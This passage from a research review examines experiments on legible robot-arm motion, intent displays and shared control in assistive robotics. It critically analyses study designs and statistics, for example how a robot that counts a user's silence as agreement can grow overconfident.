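The advantage of exaggerated paths has not appeared in every experiment. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people near a real Baxter, a two-armed robot built to work alongside humans. A row of 15 cups stood in front of the robot, and 10 of them were targets. As the arm moved, participants turned a physical pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. Each person watched 150 reaches, each lasting 8 seconds.

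The experimenters compared five kinds of movement. People settled on the right cup fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. An exaggerated curve with the hand pointing at the cup came second, but the difference was not statistically significant in any comparison. The study therefore shows no benefit from the curve, but does not establish that it did harm.

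Pointing made more difference than the shape of the path. When the hand followed the same straight line with its fingers facing down, people took significantly longer to settle on the cup. In the early stages, people were slowest to read the movement that changed the robot's joint angles as little as possible, a common aim in motion planning. This movement often carried the hand past the target and back. People got better at reading it with practice, but never read it as quickly as the straight pointing movement.

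Zhao and colleagues attribute the curve's poor results to the number of cups, which fits the theory's prediction for a goal with neighbours on both sides. The researchers also used a fixed design for the curves, based on earlier work on legibility, and did not use an optimiser to adapt them to the row of cups.

*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) used only two objects, so crowding can't explain its result. The first step was to study how people signal a goal to one another. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles in two rounds, one with an experimenter watching and one with the experimenter ignoring them, in varying order. In the watched round, they were told to make their choice clear through movement alone. They slowed their reaches from 650 to 750 milliseconds on average, opened their hand relatively earlier and often changed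 their grip, for instance taking the farther bottle from above. They rarely exaggerated their path noticeably.

The team then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm. Thirty people watched 96 short videos covering every combination of cues, and stopped each one when they could name the target. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched by then, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better.

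| Cues added to an ordinary reach | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Slower movement | 0.504 |
| Different grip | 0.515 |
| Slower movement and different grip | 0.460 |
| Exaggerated path and different grip | 0.493 |
| All of these, with the hand opening earlier | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses significantly worse, the opposite of what Dragan and Srinivasa had found. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the flat video, seen from a single viewpoint, hid the depth of the movement. Their robot also always exaggerated in the horizontal plane, even when one object stood partly in front of the other. The benefit of slower movement may come partly from the scoring, because a person's reaction time is a smaller fraction of a longer video.

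An exaggerated path is one option among several, and the best choice may differ between robots. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared methods from earlier research in a series of experiments and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and on how the experimenters measured success. Kebüde and colleagues summarise that work as finding that simple, straight movements could be as expressive as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. An assistive arm that turned its fingers towards the fork early would get some of the benefit of legible motion without a detour.

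### Cluttered tables

Real tables often hold more than two objects, rarely in a neat row. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to watch two Baxter robots in person, one with five objects in a row in front of it and the other with 20 in a jumble. On the researchers' measure of clutter, which compares the arrangement with an even spread, the row scored 1 and the jumble 0.06. Each robot paused during every reach, and participants ranked the five objects they thought it was most likely reaching for.

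The experimenters measured how far people's guesses were from the correct object. Guesses were significantly farther off in the cluttered scene than with the neat row, whichever of two legible planners the robot used. The cluttered scene also had more objects, so a random guess would be right one time in 20, compared with one time in five for the neat row. The comparison still reflects the difficulty a person would face at a crowded table.

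One planner was an established design from the same research that produced the best practical scoring method in Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison. It keeps the hand high until it is above the target, then lowers it. The other planner was new and moves the hand as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it. The two were about equally easy to read with five objects, but with 20, people's guesses were significantly closer to the target when the robot used the new planner. Even then, people were often unsure after the first part of the movement, when a warning of a wrong guess would be most useful.

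Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues conclude that a planner that succeeds in a tidy scene may not work in a cluttered one. They did not test an ordinary direct reach, so we can't tell from their results whether either planner was better than making no special effort to be legible. When asked for suggestions, many participants recommended straight lines and smoother movement. People found sharp turns and sudden stops confusing, although the stops were part of the experiment, and some disliked the established planner's hovering.

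Legible motion might help busy observers more than these studies suggest. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues collected answers through a web page, then switched to the physical pointer, which took less mental effort. The gap between the best and worst movements shrank after the switch, and they suggest that distraction could make differences in legibility larger. Operators have to attend to a joystick as well as the arm, so this would be worth testing with them.

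### Gaze, words and lights

People also read a robot's goal from cues other than its path. *Action Anticipation* (2018) modelled a robot's eye and arm movements on those of humans, asked people to predict what it would do, and concluded that gaze was important for making the whole movement readable. *Legibility of robot arm movements* (2025) stopped a humanoid's reach 60% or 80% of the way to its target and varied whether the robot looked where it was pointing. The results supported the researchers' expectation that gaze and pointing together would be easier to read than either alone. Many assistive arms have no head or eyes, but a designer could add another kind of signal.

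*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Each of the 210 people recruited online watched ten clips, about ten seconds long, from a set of 78. In each clip, the robot was about to turn, set off, pass a pedestrian or deal with one at a crossing. After each clip, people picked which of six actions they thought the robot would take next, and rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in the answer and their trust in the robot to move safely around people.

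In some clips the robot used body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way. In others it used lights, a written phrase or the same phrase spoken aloud. Still others combined signals that agreed with or contradicted each other. The robot took the same route in every clip of a given scenario.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
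| Body language | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | not given |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Body language tripled the rate of correct predictions, and words raised it to twice that level. The high scores for words are unsurprising, since the robot's screen might read "TURNING LEFT" when one of the possible answers was "Turn Left". The researchers had also enlarged the screen in the videos, and they warn that text and speech may be easier to understand on video than from a robot in a noisy street. The comparison also does not quite test legible motion, because nobody had optimised the postures to reveal a goal and the route never changed.

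People's confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy. With no signal, they did no better than random guessing among the six options, yet their confidence was above the middle of the scale. Body language made them right far more often but significantly less confident, so confidence ratings alone would have made it look worse than no signal.

People were no more accurate with two signals that agreed than with text or speech alone, though they were slightly more confident. Trust was lowest with no signal, at about 4.5, and above 5 with text or speech, but these differences were not statistically significant.

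Contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, did less damage than Cohen and colleagues expected. Confidence was lower than when signals agreed, and it fell more when body language contradicted words or lights than when words contradicted lights. But it was no lower than with no signal at all, and trust dropped only slightly. An arm under shared control could easily produce such a contradiction if its screen read "fork" while the operator steered the hand towards the spoon. The people in this study risked nothing by trusting a robot in a short clip, and someone about to step into its path might take the contradiction more seriously.

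## Experiments on joint tasks: does readable motion help people act?

In a joint task, people have to act on the robot's goal rather than just name it while watching a video. For example, they might fetch whatever goes with the object the robot is reaching for. They may recognise the goal sooner but not finish sooner, because they hesitate, double-check or wait for the robot. Experiments on joint tasks therefore measure what people do as well as how early they infer the goal. In most of these experiments, the robot has its own goal and the person adapts to it. Only a few studies have people correct a robot or share control with one.

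### Filling tea orders

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Both put their items on a tray. To know which ingredients to collect, the participant had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for.

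Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back ones, so they only had to infer its choice in the first and third orders. For the second and fourth, only one cup was left in the row. The front cups stood far apart, so even a direct reach was easy to read. The back cups were closer together and farther from the robot, so the third order was the main test of whether readable motion helped.

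Each participant worked with three "programs", in varying order. One used predictable motion, which went efficiently to the cup. Another used legible motion, which the optimiser had exaggerated to one side. The third used what Dragan and colleagues call *functional* motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. It came from a randomised planner, so the experimenters generated a few paths and chose the one with the lowest legibility score. They wanted to show what happens when such a planner produces a misleading path by accident. This choice makes functional motion look worse than it would on average, but it doesn't affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion. All the movements took the same amount of time.

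In the third order, people inferred the target cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They were by far the slowest with functional motion. In the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

Much of the time saved was lost by the end of the order. Total task time, measured until the last ingredient touched the tray, did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). Video showed that some people started on the right ingredients early, then slowed down to look back at the robot and check their guess. Even so, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two motions were equally fast. The paper's degrees of freedom also suggest that the test didn't account for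 the same people trying all three motions, which would make a small, consistent gain harder to detect. Legible motion probably saved some time overall, but less than the 33% suggests.

When asked to choose, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible program, but they did not rate it significantly higher than predictable motion on trust, fluency or safety. They rated both well above functional motion. There may have been little room for a difference, since participants gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 for how easy it was to tell what the robot was reaching for, and legible motion 6.61. Both must have seemed clear next to the erratic functional motion.

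Some people saw a purpose in the functional motion, although it had none. They thought the robot was searching, picking a cup at random or trying to trick them, and a couple rated this program the most intelligent of the three. If a robot arm wanders for no reason, its operator might likewise take the wandering as a sign of what the robot has inferred.

### Rationalising the motion

Participants also rated how well each motion matched what they would have expected if they had known which cup was the goal. They tended to rate legible motion as more predictable, even though the planner generated predictable motion to match such expectations and the practice round had used it. Some called the predictable motion's direct reach inefficient, or wrongly thought it had started towards the other cup.

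Dragan and colleagues call this *rationalisation*, meaning that the motion that made the task easier came to seem like the natural one. Their evidence is that ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at .91. That figure probably overstates the effect because it includes functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. Those low ratings would produce a strong correlation even if people had judged the other two motions accurately.

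A follow-up study of sixteen people online provides better evidence. They saw a movement from the practice round and imagined how the robot would reach for the cup in the ambiguous order. They then watched videos of the predictable and legible motions and chose the one closer to what they had imagined. With no tea to prepare, they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. The reported p-value of .0251 matches 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice. The sample was small, and imagining the movement beforehand may have both removed the need to infer a goal and made people judge more carefully.

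If rationalisation occurs, an exaggerated movement may bother people less than the theory implies, as long as they need the information it conveys. An operator who is already sure that the arm is going for the fork might still see the same movement as a detour. Questionnaires about whether a robot "moved as expected" may also partly measure how helpful it was.

### Does an earlier inference lead to faster work?

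Robots can also learn readable motion without a model of the observer. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017), a humanoid robot reached for a button, and a person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which one the robot was reaching for. The robot varied its movements and received a reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. In experiments with 30 people, its movements became easier to read, even without instructions to be legible. Movements it had learned with one person were also easier for others to read.

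An earlier paper on the same approach, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (2015), reports two experiments in which people predicted the robot's intentions sooner and the pairs completed their tasks faster and more reliably. Unlike in the tea study, the time saved lasted to the end of the task. This may be because the robots had trained for exactly that outcome. In the button task, the person also had only one quick action to do, which left little opportunity to look back and check.

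Late information does more harm when the person has a deadline. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), people took a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality, using a tool that had to match the peg's final angle. The robot turned the peg before moving it forward, during the first or second half of the movement, or throughout. It then held the peg still for only 550 milliseconds before pulling back.

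Keenan and Dessing found that people took longest to reach the peg when the robot turned it late. They also picked it up less often than when the robot turned it beforehand or throughout. The researchers report no advantage to turning it in the first half rather than throughout. People seem to have needed the information early enough to adjust, but gained nothing measurable from getting it even earlier. These results come from 19 people. The researchers excluded five others who had missed more than half the pegs and who might have been the most affected by late information.

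*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) combined readable motion with a robot that predicted its partner's choice of cup. The person picked up a cup from the left or right side of a table, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then carried its cup to one of two bins, and the person had to pour into the same bin. With intent recognition on, the robot tracked a blue glove on the person's hand and predicted which cup they would take before they grasped it. With recognition off, it waited until the person had taken a cup. The robot's movement to the bin was either direct or legible. Eighteen students tried all four combinations.

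Legible motion improved ratings of the team's fluency and of the robot's contribution and capability. It had only a marginal effect on how soon people first moved towards a bin (p < .09) and no significant effect on how long they then took to begin pouring. Intent recognition did not significantly improve performance. Still, 14 of the 18 participants said that one program was clearly better than the others, and seven of them chose the one with both legible motion and intent recognition.

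The effect on time was weak partly because many participants timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's rather than trying to be fast. Chang and colleagues therefore also looked at the share of the task in which both were moving. This share was lowest with direct motion and no recognition. Adding either legible motion or recognition raised it, but adding both did not raise it further. The researchers suggest that people were matching the robot's pace, which was consistently quick with recognition alone and consistently slow with legible motion alone.

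The analysis also excluded trials in which the robot needed more than two reaches to recognise the person's choice. This is reasonable for a test of working recognition, but it removes the cases in which people had to deal with a robot that failed to recognise their choice.

### Correcting a robot that makes mistakes

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment by Yale University researchers in which 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes, one at a time, into holes of matching colours. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and push it towards the right hole. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from these corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, and everyone received the maximum payment.

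Half the participants supervised a reliable robot, whose plans would have succeeded without help in 75% of trials, and the other half supervised an unreliable one, whose plans would have succeeded in 25%. When a plan was wrong, the robot was equally likely to head for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot on the bench near the right hole. In each half, ten people saw legible movements, ten saw direct ones and ten saw misleading ones that started towards other holes.

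The researchers measured how many seconds passed before the first correction, and, at that point, how much of the planned path was left and how far the goals suggested by the arm's movement diverged from the right one. To judge the quality of corrections, they counted the failures people let through and the good placements people interrupted, and measured how close the first push brought the shape to its correct position and angle.

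They had expected legible motion to lead to earlier corrections and more accurate decisions about when to step in, but they found no evidence of either.

| Robot | Motion | Average time of first correction | Path still to go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Direct | 13.5 s | 14% |
| Reliable | Legible | 13.6 s | 16% |
| Unreliable | Direct | 14.3 s | 5% |
| Unreliable | Legible | 14.8 s | 4% |

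People mostly let the arm get close to its destination before they touched it, perhaps partly because of the task. When the robot was heading for a spot just beside the right hole, even a very legible movement would have looked correct until near the end. Legibility might have made more difference in a test with only wrong-coloured holes. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

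The robot's reliability had clearer effects. People corrected the reliable robot earlier, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and wait. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

They also report that people left uncorrected 11.3% of the unreliable robot's failures but only 2.8% of the reliable robot's. These figures don't fit the paper's totals. The unreliable robot planned 1,440 failures across its 30 supervisors. If people had left 11.3% of those uncorrected, and interrupted as few good placements as the paper reports, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper counts 1,411. The totals fit much better if the paper swapped the labels of two measures, the share of failures that people left uncorrected and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. In that case, people left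 uncorrected 4.1% of the unreliable robot's failures and 7.1% of the reliable robot's, which would agree with the researchers' prediction that people overlook more mistakes by a robot that is usually right. Legibility had no significant effect on either measure.

The paper examines whether people who pushed harder were also more precise, but does not compare how precise corrections were under each kind of motion. The correlation was weak at best. For the unreliable robot, it was 0.18 with direct motion and 0.01 with legible motion. The researchers suggest that designers consider predictable motion for an unreliable robot, to encourage more careful corrections, but differences this small are weak evidence for a design rule.

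### Motion as the only signal in shared control

The supervisors at Yale let go of the arm when it was doing well. In shared control, however, the operator's commands are part of the motion they are trying to read. Very few studies have tested whether operators in shared control can tell which goal the robot has inferred for them without a display.

The most direct test is the on-screen experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which operators almost always identified the inferred target when assistance was legible but did little better than chance when it was direct. When asked at the same pause whether the robot had understood them, operators said yes in 38% of trials with direct assistance, 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with high legibility. The last two figures are identical to those for identifying the target, as we would expect if operators named their own target whenever they thought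 the robot had understood them.

The main effect of legible motion may therefore have been to reassure operators. With direct assistance, they often thought the robot had misunderstood them, or could not tell whether it had, so they kept pushing. They pushed less with legible assistance, by 47% on screen and by a smaller amount with the real arm. People who used the real arm also rated the robot's behaviour as more intuitive with legible assistance (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1) and their collaboration with it as better (8.2, compared with 5.3). These results support legible motion as a way to save effort when the robot is right, but we can learn little from them about how soon an operator would notice a wrong guess.

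Other experiments use motion alone mainly as a baseline for evaluating displays. In experiments by Hoegerman and colleagues, operators who saw only the arm's movement gave more input than those who also saw the robot's belief on a screen.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, used exaggerated assistance for a different purpose, to teach operators how to push the joystick. A robot's *convention* is the rule it uses to interpret joystick input. Under the usual noisily rational model, pushing straight at the fork is weak evidence for the fork if the spoon is close by. Pushing toward the side of the fork away from the spoon is stronger evidence, but a new operator has no reason to know that.

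Their robot demonstrates the more informative push by moving that way itself. At each moment it takes the most likely goal and, among actions at most ε worse than the best one for reaching it, picks the one that would most raise the probability it assigns to that goal if the operator had made it. In our fork-and-spoon example, the sideways step adds 0.47 units to the path, so the robot could take it only if ε were at least 0.47. At ε = 0 it would help by the most efficient route. In the experiment, ε shrank to zero as the arm approached its goal.

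Jonnavittula and Losey also prove that such demonstrations reduce the number of wrong pushes in the long run, assuming that the operator copies the robot. The expected total stops growing with demonstrations, but grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions when the operator learns by trial and error.

In one experiment, 27 participants used a joystick to steer a real robot arm to a soup can or a notepad, which the experimenters moved closer together over three rounds. One group got ordinary assistance, another got ordinary assistance with written instructions (such as to point the joystick "left and down" for a notepad), and the third got exaggerated assistance. A trial counted as a success if the participant completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all participants. The group with exaggerated assistance succeeded significantly more often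 than the group with ordinary assistance alone in every round, and more often than the group with instructions in the last two.

The exaggerated group also did best with a deliberately odd convention, in which small left-and-right joystick movements meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "reach for the can". Motion may be a good way to teach a gesture that is awkward to describe in words.

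The lesson did not carry over to a new arrangement of the objects. When participants steered there without assistance, the average probability the robot assigned to their true goal was only 2 to 4 percentage points higher than before the training, regardless of group. They may have seen no reason to exaggerate, since the robot was only following their commands. The experimenters also never asked participants which goal the robot had inferred, so the results show that people adapted to the robot's motion, but not that they could tell from it what the robot had inferred.

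Eight of the nine people in the exaggerated group adapted within one or two interactions. The ninth never did, and pushed the opposite way to cancel the guidance and go straight to the object. Under the usual convention, this can also mislead the robot. Suppose the robot correctly infers that the operator wants the fork and swings its arm right to show this. If the operator pushes left just to straighten the path, the robot counts that push as evidence for the spoon.

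## Experiments that switch a goal display on and off

A display can show the operator which goal the robot has inferred without sending the arm on a detour. It might also save effort, since Liu and colleagues found that operators kept steering when they could not tell that the robot had inferred their goal. There is reasonable evidence that displays reduce how much people steer, but much less evidence that they help people notice a wrong guess.

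### Wheelchairs with augmented reality

An early study of displays for shared control, *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018), gave wheelchair drivers a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view. The chair passed the joystick command straight to the motors unless the projected path would hit something, in which case it substituted a safer command close to the driver's own. It did not infer where the driver wanted to go.

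The headset showed a rear-view camera image, a grey path on the floor and green markers where that path met an obstacle. It also showed two floating arrows, a green one for the driver's command and a red one for the command the chair carried out.

Sixteen able-bodied people drove the same indoor route four times, one group with these graphics and the other wearing the headset without them. The group without graphics was faster in every round, including the fourth, when neither group had them, so the groups may have differed in skill from the start. But the group with graphics improved more from its first round.

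Many drivers misunderstood the arrows and wondered whether they were supposed to match the red one. They rated the arrows 3.1 out of 5 on average, and the path and obstacle markers only 2.4. The headset's narrow field of view hid much of what was on the floor, and some drivers said they rarely noticed those graphics. Drivers rated the rear-view image highest, at 4.1, and those who had the image turned their heads less when reversing. But the image showed only the corridor behind the chair, not what the controller was doing.

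In *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) added eye tracking to the headset and reported that drivers recovered faster from adverse events in which the chair did not behave as they expected. This is close to measuring how quickly people correct a wrong guess, but the surprise came from how the chair helped, not from a mistaken goal. Zolotas developed a way to infer drivers' intentions in his doctoral thesis, *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, but he tested it separately, on recorded driving data.

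### Marking the goal, with or without the path

Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, used augmented reality with a robot arm that infers its user's goal. They asked 27 people to pick up four objects from a table by steering a Fetch robot with a PlayStation controller. Everyone wore a HoloLens, which displayed a letter indicating which object to pick up next.

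One group saw nothing else. A second group saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal. The third group saw the sphere and virtual copies of the robot's gripper at points along its planned path to the object.

The robot kept a separate probability for each way of grasping each object, and added these to get each object's probability. It began to help, and the sphere appeared, only when one object passed 50%. An operator who saw no sphere could therefore tell that no object had passed 50%. But once the sphere appeared, it looked the same whether the probability was 51% or 99%.

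Each person first steered without help, then used three levels of assistance in random order, with the robot's share of the blended command set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.99 the operator's push hardly moves the arm. The operator can correct a wrong guess only by pushing until the robot's belief changes, so knowing that belief should be especially useful.

| Average result | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
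| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of assistance | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

Displaying the goal and path together significantly raised acceptance (p = .010) and predictability (p = .031) compared with no display. The goal marker alone did not significantly raise either (p = .694 and .992). The predictability score came from two statements, one about understanding why the robot moved as it did and one about finding its movement predictable. Even with the goal and path displayed, the average answer was barely above the middle of the scale. Usability did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about nine people in each, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

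The small groups also make it hard to say how much the path added. Brooks and Szafir tested each display against no display, but did not report a test comparing the two displays. A significant result for one and not for the other doesn't establish that they differ. The published statistics imply a gap between the two displays of about 2.3 standard errors for acceptance and 2.5 for predictability. Both figures are slightly below the threshold for significance in pairwise comparisons of three groups. The path probably helped, but a larger study would need to confirm it.

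No group saw the path, a row of virtual grippers, without the sphere. The path ended at the object, so it would have revealed the goal by itself, and the sphere may have been redundant. Brooks and Szafir leave this question to future work. They conclude that people may need to know how the robot will reach the goal, as well as what the goal is, before they hand over control.

One reason could be that a sensible path can look wrong. An arm may have to move away from an object briefly because one of its joints has reached its limit. An operator who sees the sphere on the right object but the arm heading elsewhere might still take over, whereas the virtual grippers would show that the detour was planned.

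The layout of the table may also have made the goal marker less useful. The four objects were far apart, so the arm's movement alone may have been enough to show the goal. In the tea-making experiment by Dragan and colleagues, legible motion also had no advantage when the cups were far apart. The marker might help an operator more when the robot is choosing between objects that are close together, such as a fork and the spoon right beside it.

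The acceptance scores don't show whether people let go at the right moments, because the paper combines moments when the robot was right with moments when it was wrong. The experimenters had assigned the objects, so they knew which was which. The paper reports that failed grasps were about equally common in all three groups, which suggests that people who let go more did not fail more often. We don't know how often the robot guessed wrong, or how long people took to notice.

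The effect on effort is also unclear. People needed an average of 89 control actions per grasp without help, and 85, 65 and 44 as the level of assistance rose. The assistance therefore worked, but the paper does not break these figures down by display. Brooks and Szafir also suggest that seeing the robot's path may change the path people try to take. If it does, the two commands would conflict less because the operator had yielded to the robot, whether or not the robot's path was better.

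### Showing the belief as percentages

Hoegerman and colleagues gave operators more information about the robot's inference by displaying the probability it assigned to each goal. The display gave no information about the path.

They ran two studies. Online, 25 people watched an animated arm start to move among three coloured objects, then chose whether to steer it towards the green one or let it continue. Each person did this for five layouts, once with the percentages and once without. In the laboratory, ten people used a gamepad to steer a real arm to a green cube in three layouts, again with and without the percentages.

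When participants could see the robot's belief, those online were more likely to leave the robot in control, and those in the laboratory gave less input. The laboratory group also strongly preferred the version with the display.

As far as we can tell, the online result is statistically sound, since its 24 degrees of freedom fit a test that used one average per person. The laboratory result is weaker than it looks. Its 29 degrees of freedom fit a test on 30 pairs of trials, three from each of ten people, so the test treated each person's three results as though they came from three different people.

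The paper reports p < .005, but a test on the ten participants' averages would probably give a p-value between about .015 and .12. It would be about .015 if each person's three results were unrelated, and about .12 if they were identical.

Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people intervene more when the display shows a wrong guess. This finding would matter most for correction, but the tests they report don't establish it. The tests combine trials in which the robot was right with trials in which it was wrong, and the combined total can fall for different reasons.

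Suppose the robot guesses the goal correctly in eight of ten trials, and people push it ten times per trial without a display. If the display cut this to six when the guess was right and raised it to fourteen when the guess was wrong, the total would fall from 100 to 76. If it cut pushes to six in every trial, the total would fall to 60. Only in the first case are people using the display to correct the robot.

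The laboratory study rules out the worst version of the second case. A trial ended only when the arm reached the green cube, so nobody could save effort by letting it finish at the wrong one. But participants could have let it travel some way in the wrong direction before stepping in. Belsare and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. In their study of 25 people, feedback reduced corrective interventions and improved the match between the inferred and intended goals.

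### When letting go counts as agreement

If people respond to a display by letting go when it is right, then letting go tells the robot something. Hoegerman and colleagues used this idea to change the robot's model of its user. In the noisily rational model, the user is more likely to choose an action the less it costs them. Without a display, the cost is

cost = change in distance to the goal + effort

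where effort is the size of the push, and moving closer makes the change in distance negative. With a display, it becomes

cost = change in distance to the goal + (displayed belief in that goal) × effort

Suppose the screen gives the fork 80% and the spoon 20%. A user who wants the fork can see that the robot is about to fetch it, so pushing would be mostly wasted effort, but a user who wants the spoon has good reason to push. The revised model captures this by weighting effort four times as heavily for the fork as for the spoon.

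A simplified example shows how silence can then become evidence. Let the user have just two options at each moment, to do nothing or to push one unit towards their goal, and set the model's rationality constant, β, to 1. Doing nothing always costs 0. Without a display, pushing costs −1 + 1 = 0 as well. The user is equally likely to push or not, whichever goal they have in mind, so silence leaves the robot's belief in the fork at 0.80. With the display, the two goals come apart:

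| The user wants | Cost of pushing | Probability of doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fork, shown as 80% | −1 + 0.80 = −0.20 | 0.45 |
| The spoon, shown as 20% | −1 + 0.20 = −0.80 | 0.31 |

Silence is now more likely from someone who wants the fork, so Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief in the fork from 0.80 to about 0.85. If the user stays silent for two more moments and the screen keeps showing the robot's current belief, that belief rises to 0.90 and then 0.94.

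Hoegerman and colleagues' controller works differently because its published update leaves out normalisation, which divides by the total for all the actions the user could have taken. Doing nothing therefore gets the same score of 0 for every goal and never changes the robot's belief. It affects only the blending, so when the user lets go, the robot gains control without becoming more confident.

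Leaving out normalisation also has an odd effect when users keep pushing. Suppose the spoon is so close to the fork that a one-unit push towards the fork also brings the hand 0.9 units closer to the spoon. With the display at 80% for the fork and β at 1, the original cost would raise the belief in the fork from 0.80 to 0.82. The revised cost lowers it to 0.71, because effort towards a goal already shown as likely counts as evidence that the user wants something else. An operator who sees that the robot is right but keeps steering out of habit would therefore lower its belief in the correct goal.

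A more basic problem is that silence doesn't always mean agreement. Users may also be silent because they have looked away from the screen, are still reading the percentages, or are slow to move the joystick because of a motor impairment. In our simplified example, three moments of inattention would raise the robot's confidence in an unconfirmed goal from 80% to 94%. A user who then looked back and saw 94% might reasonably think the robot had learned something in the meantime.

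A designer could build into the model the possibility that the user is not paying attention. If the robot assumed a 50% chance of this, the first moment of silence would raise its belief only to 0.82. An eye tracker like the one on Zolotas and Demiris's headset might help estimate that chance, although a user can look at a display without understanding it.

Researchers who train robots with human feedback have faced the same question. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues trained a small self-driving car under a supervisor who could take over at any time. Their program treats the car's driving as good enough when the supervisor doesn't intervene, except for the last 15 steps before a takeover, which it marks as bad. An assistive arm could similarly stop counting silence as approval if it came just before a push.

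On a sharp corner, the car learned to drive more smoothly from both silence and corrections than from corrections alone. With both, it needed somewhat more input from the supervisor before it stopped hitting things (311 samples compared with 223). The test was favourable because the supervisor had practised intervening consistently. In simulations, a supervisor who rarely intervened gave the car no useful feedback, and an inconsistent one limited how well it could learn to drive.

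People can also use silence to mean that something is wrong. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats, using one button for reward and another for punishment. In their first two studies, 105 people completed 227 training sessions. In 125 of these, the trainers usually rewarded correct moves and did nothing about wrong ones. In only six, they usually punished wrong moves and did nothing about correct ones, which would make silence a sign of approval.

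Loftin and colleagues had recruited some people with experience of training dogs, who often work with rewards alone. But the pattern held among online workers in a third study, where most people gave both kinds of feedback. Of those sessions, 59 were mostly reward and four mostly punishment. In the first study, people ended about 15% of sessions with a different strategy from the one they started with.

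In shared control, a joystick has no reward button, and a satisfied operator has little reason to do anything but let go. Silence therefore probably means approval more often than it does in dog training, but a robot that interprets silence the same way for everyone will still misread some users.

How long a user stays silent may also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that a robot can learn from when people step in, because the timing reflects their judgement of what it is doing. In the same team's experiment with coloured shapes, people stepped in sooner when the robot was reliable. A long silence could therefore mean that the robot is doing well, or that the user expects little of it and is waiting to see what happens.

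### Separating the display from the new rules

Hoegerman and colleagues tested their full system with 12 people, who used a real robot arm for three kitchen tasks. They brought a salt or pepper shaker to a plate of food and put it back, took a can of soda to a mug and returned it, and placed a fork or spoon on the correct side of a plate. Everyone did each task with three versions of the robot.

| Version | Shows its belief | Model of the user | Blending |
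| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without interface | No | Original | Original |
| With interface | Yes | Original | Original |
| Combined method | Yes | Revised | Revised |

People gave significantly less input with the combined method in all three tasks. They also rated it higher for how easy it was to control, how clearly it assisted them, how well it predicted their goal and how quickly it adapted. The tests on the ratings have 69 degrees of freedom, which is too many for 12 people who each rated three versions once. The analysis therefore appears to treat repeated answers from the same person as independent.

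The first two versions differ only in whether the operator can see the robot's belief, so comparing them would show what the display contributed here. The paper reports no separate test of this comparison. It gives one result per task for the reduction in input, without saying which of the two simpler versions the result refers to. The earlier studies with 25 and 10 people therefore remain the best evidence from this work for the display itself.

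The third version changed both the blending and the model of the user, so comparing it with the second shows only the combined effect of the new rules. The revised blending alone could have reduced users' input, since the arm would do more of the work even when someone paused by accident. Testing the new blending without a display would show how much of the reduction came from the blending alone, and whether people could use it safely without seeing the inferred goal.

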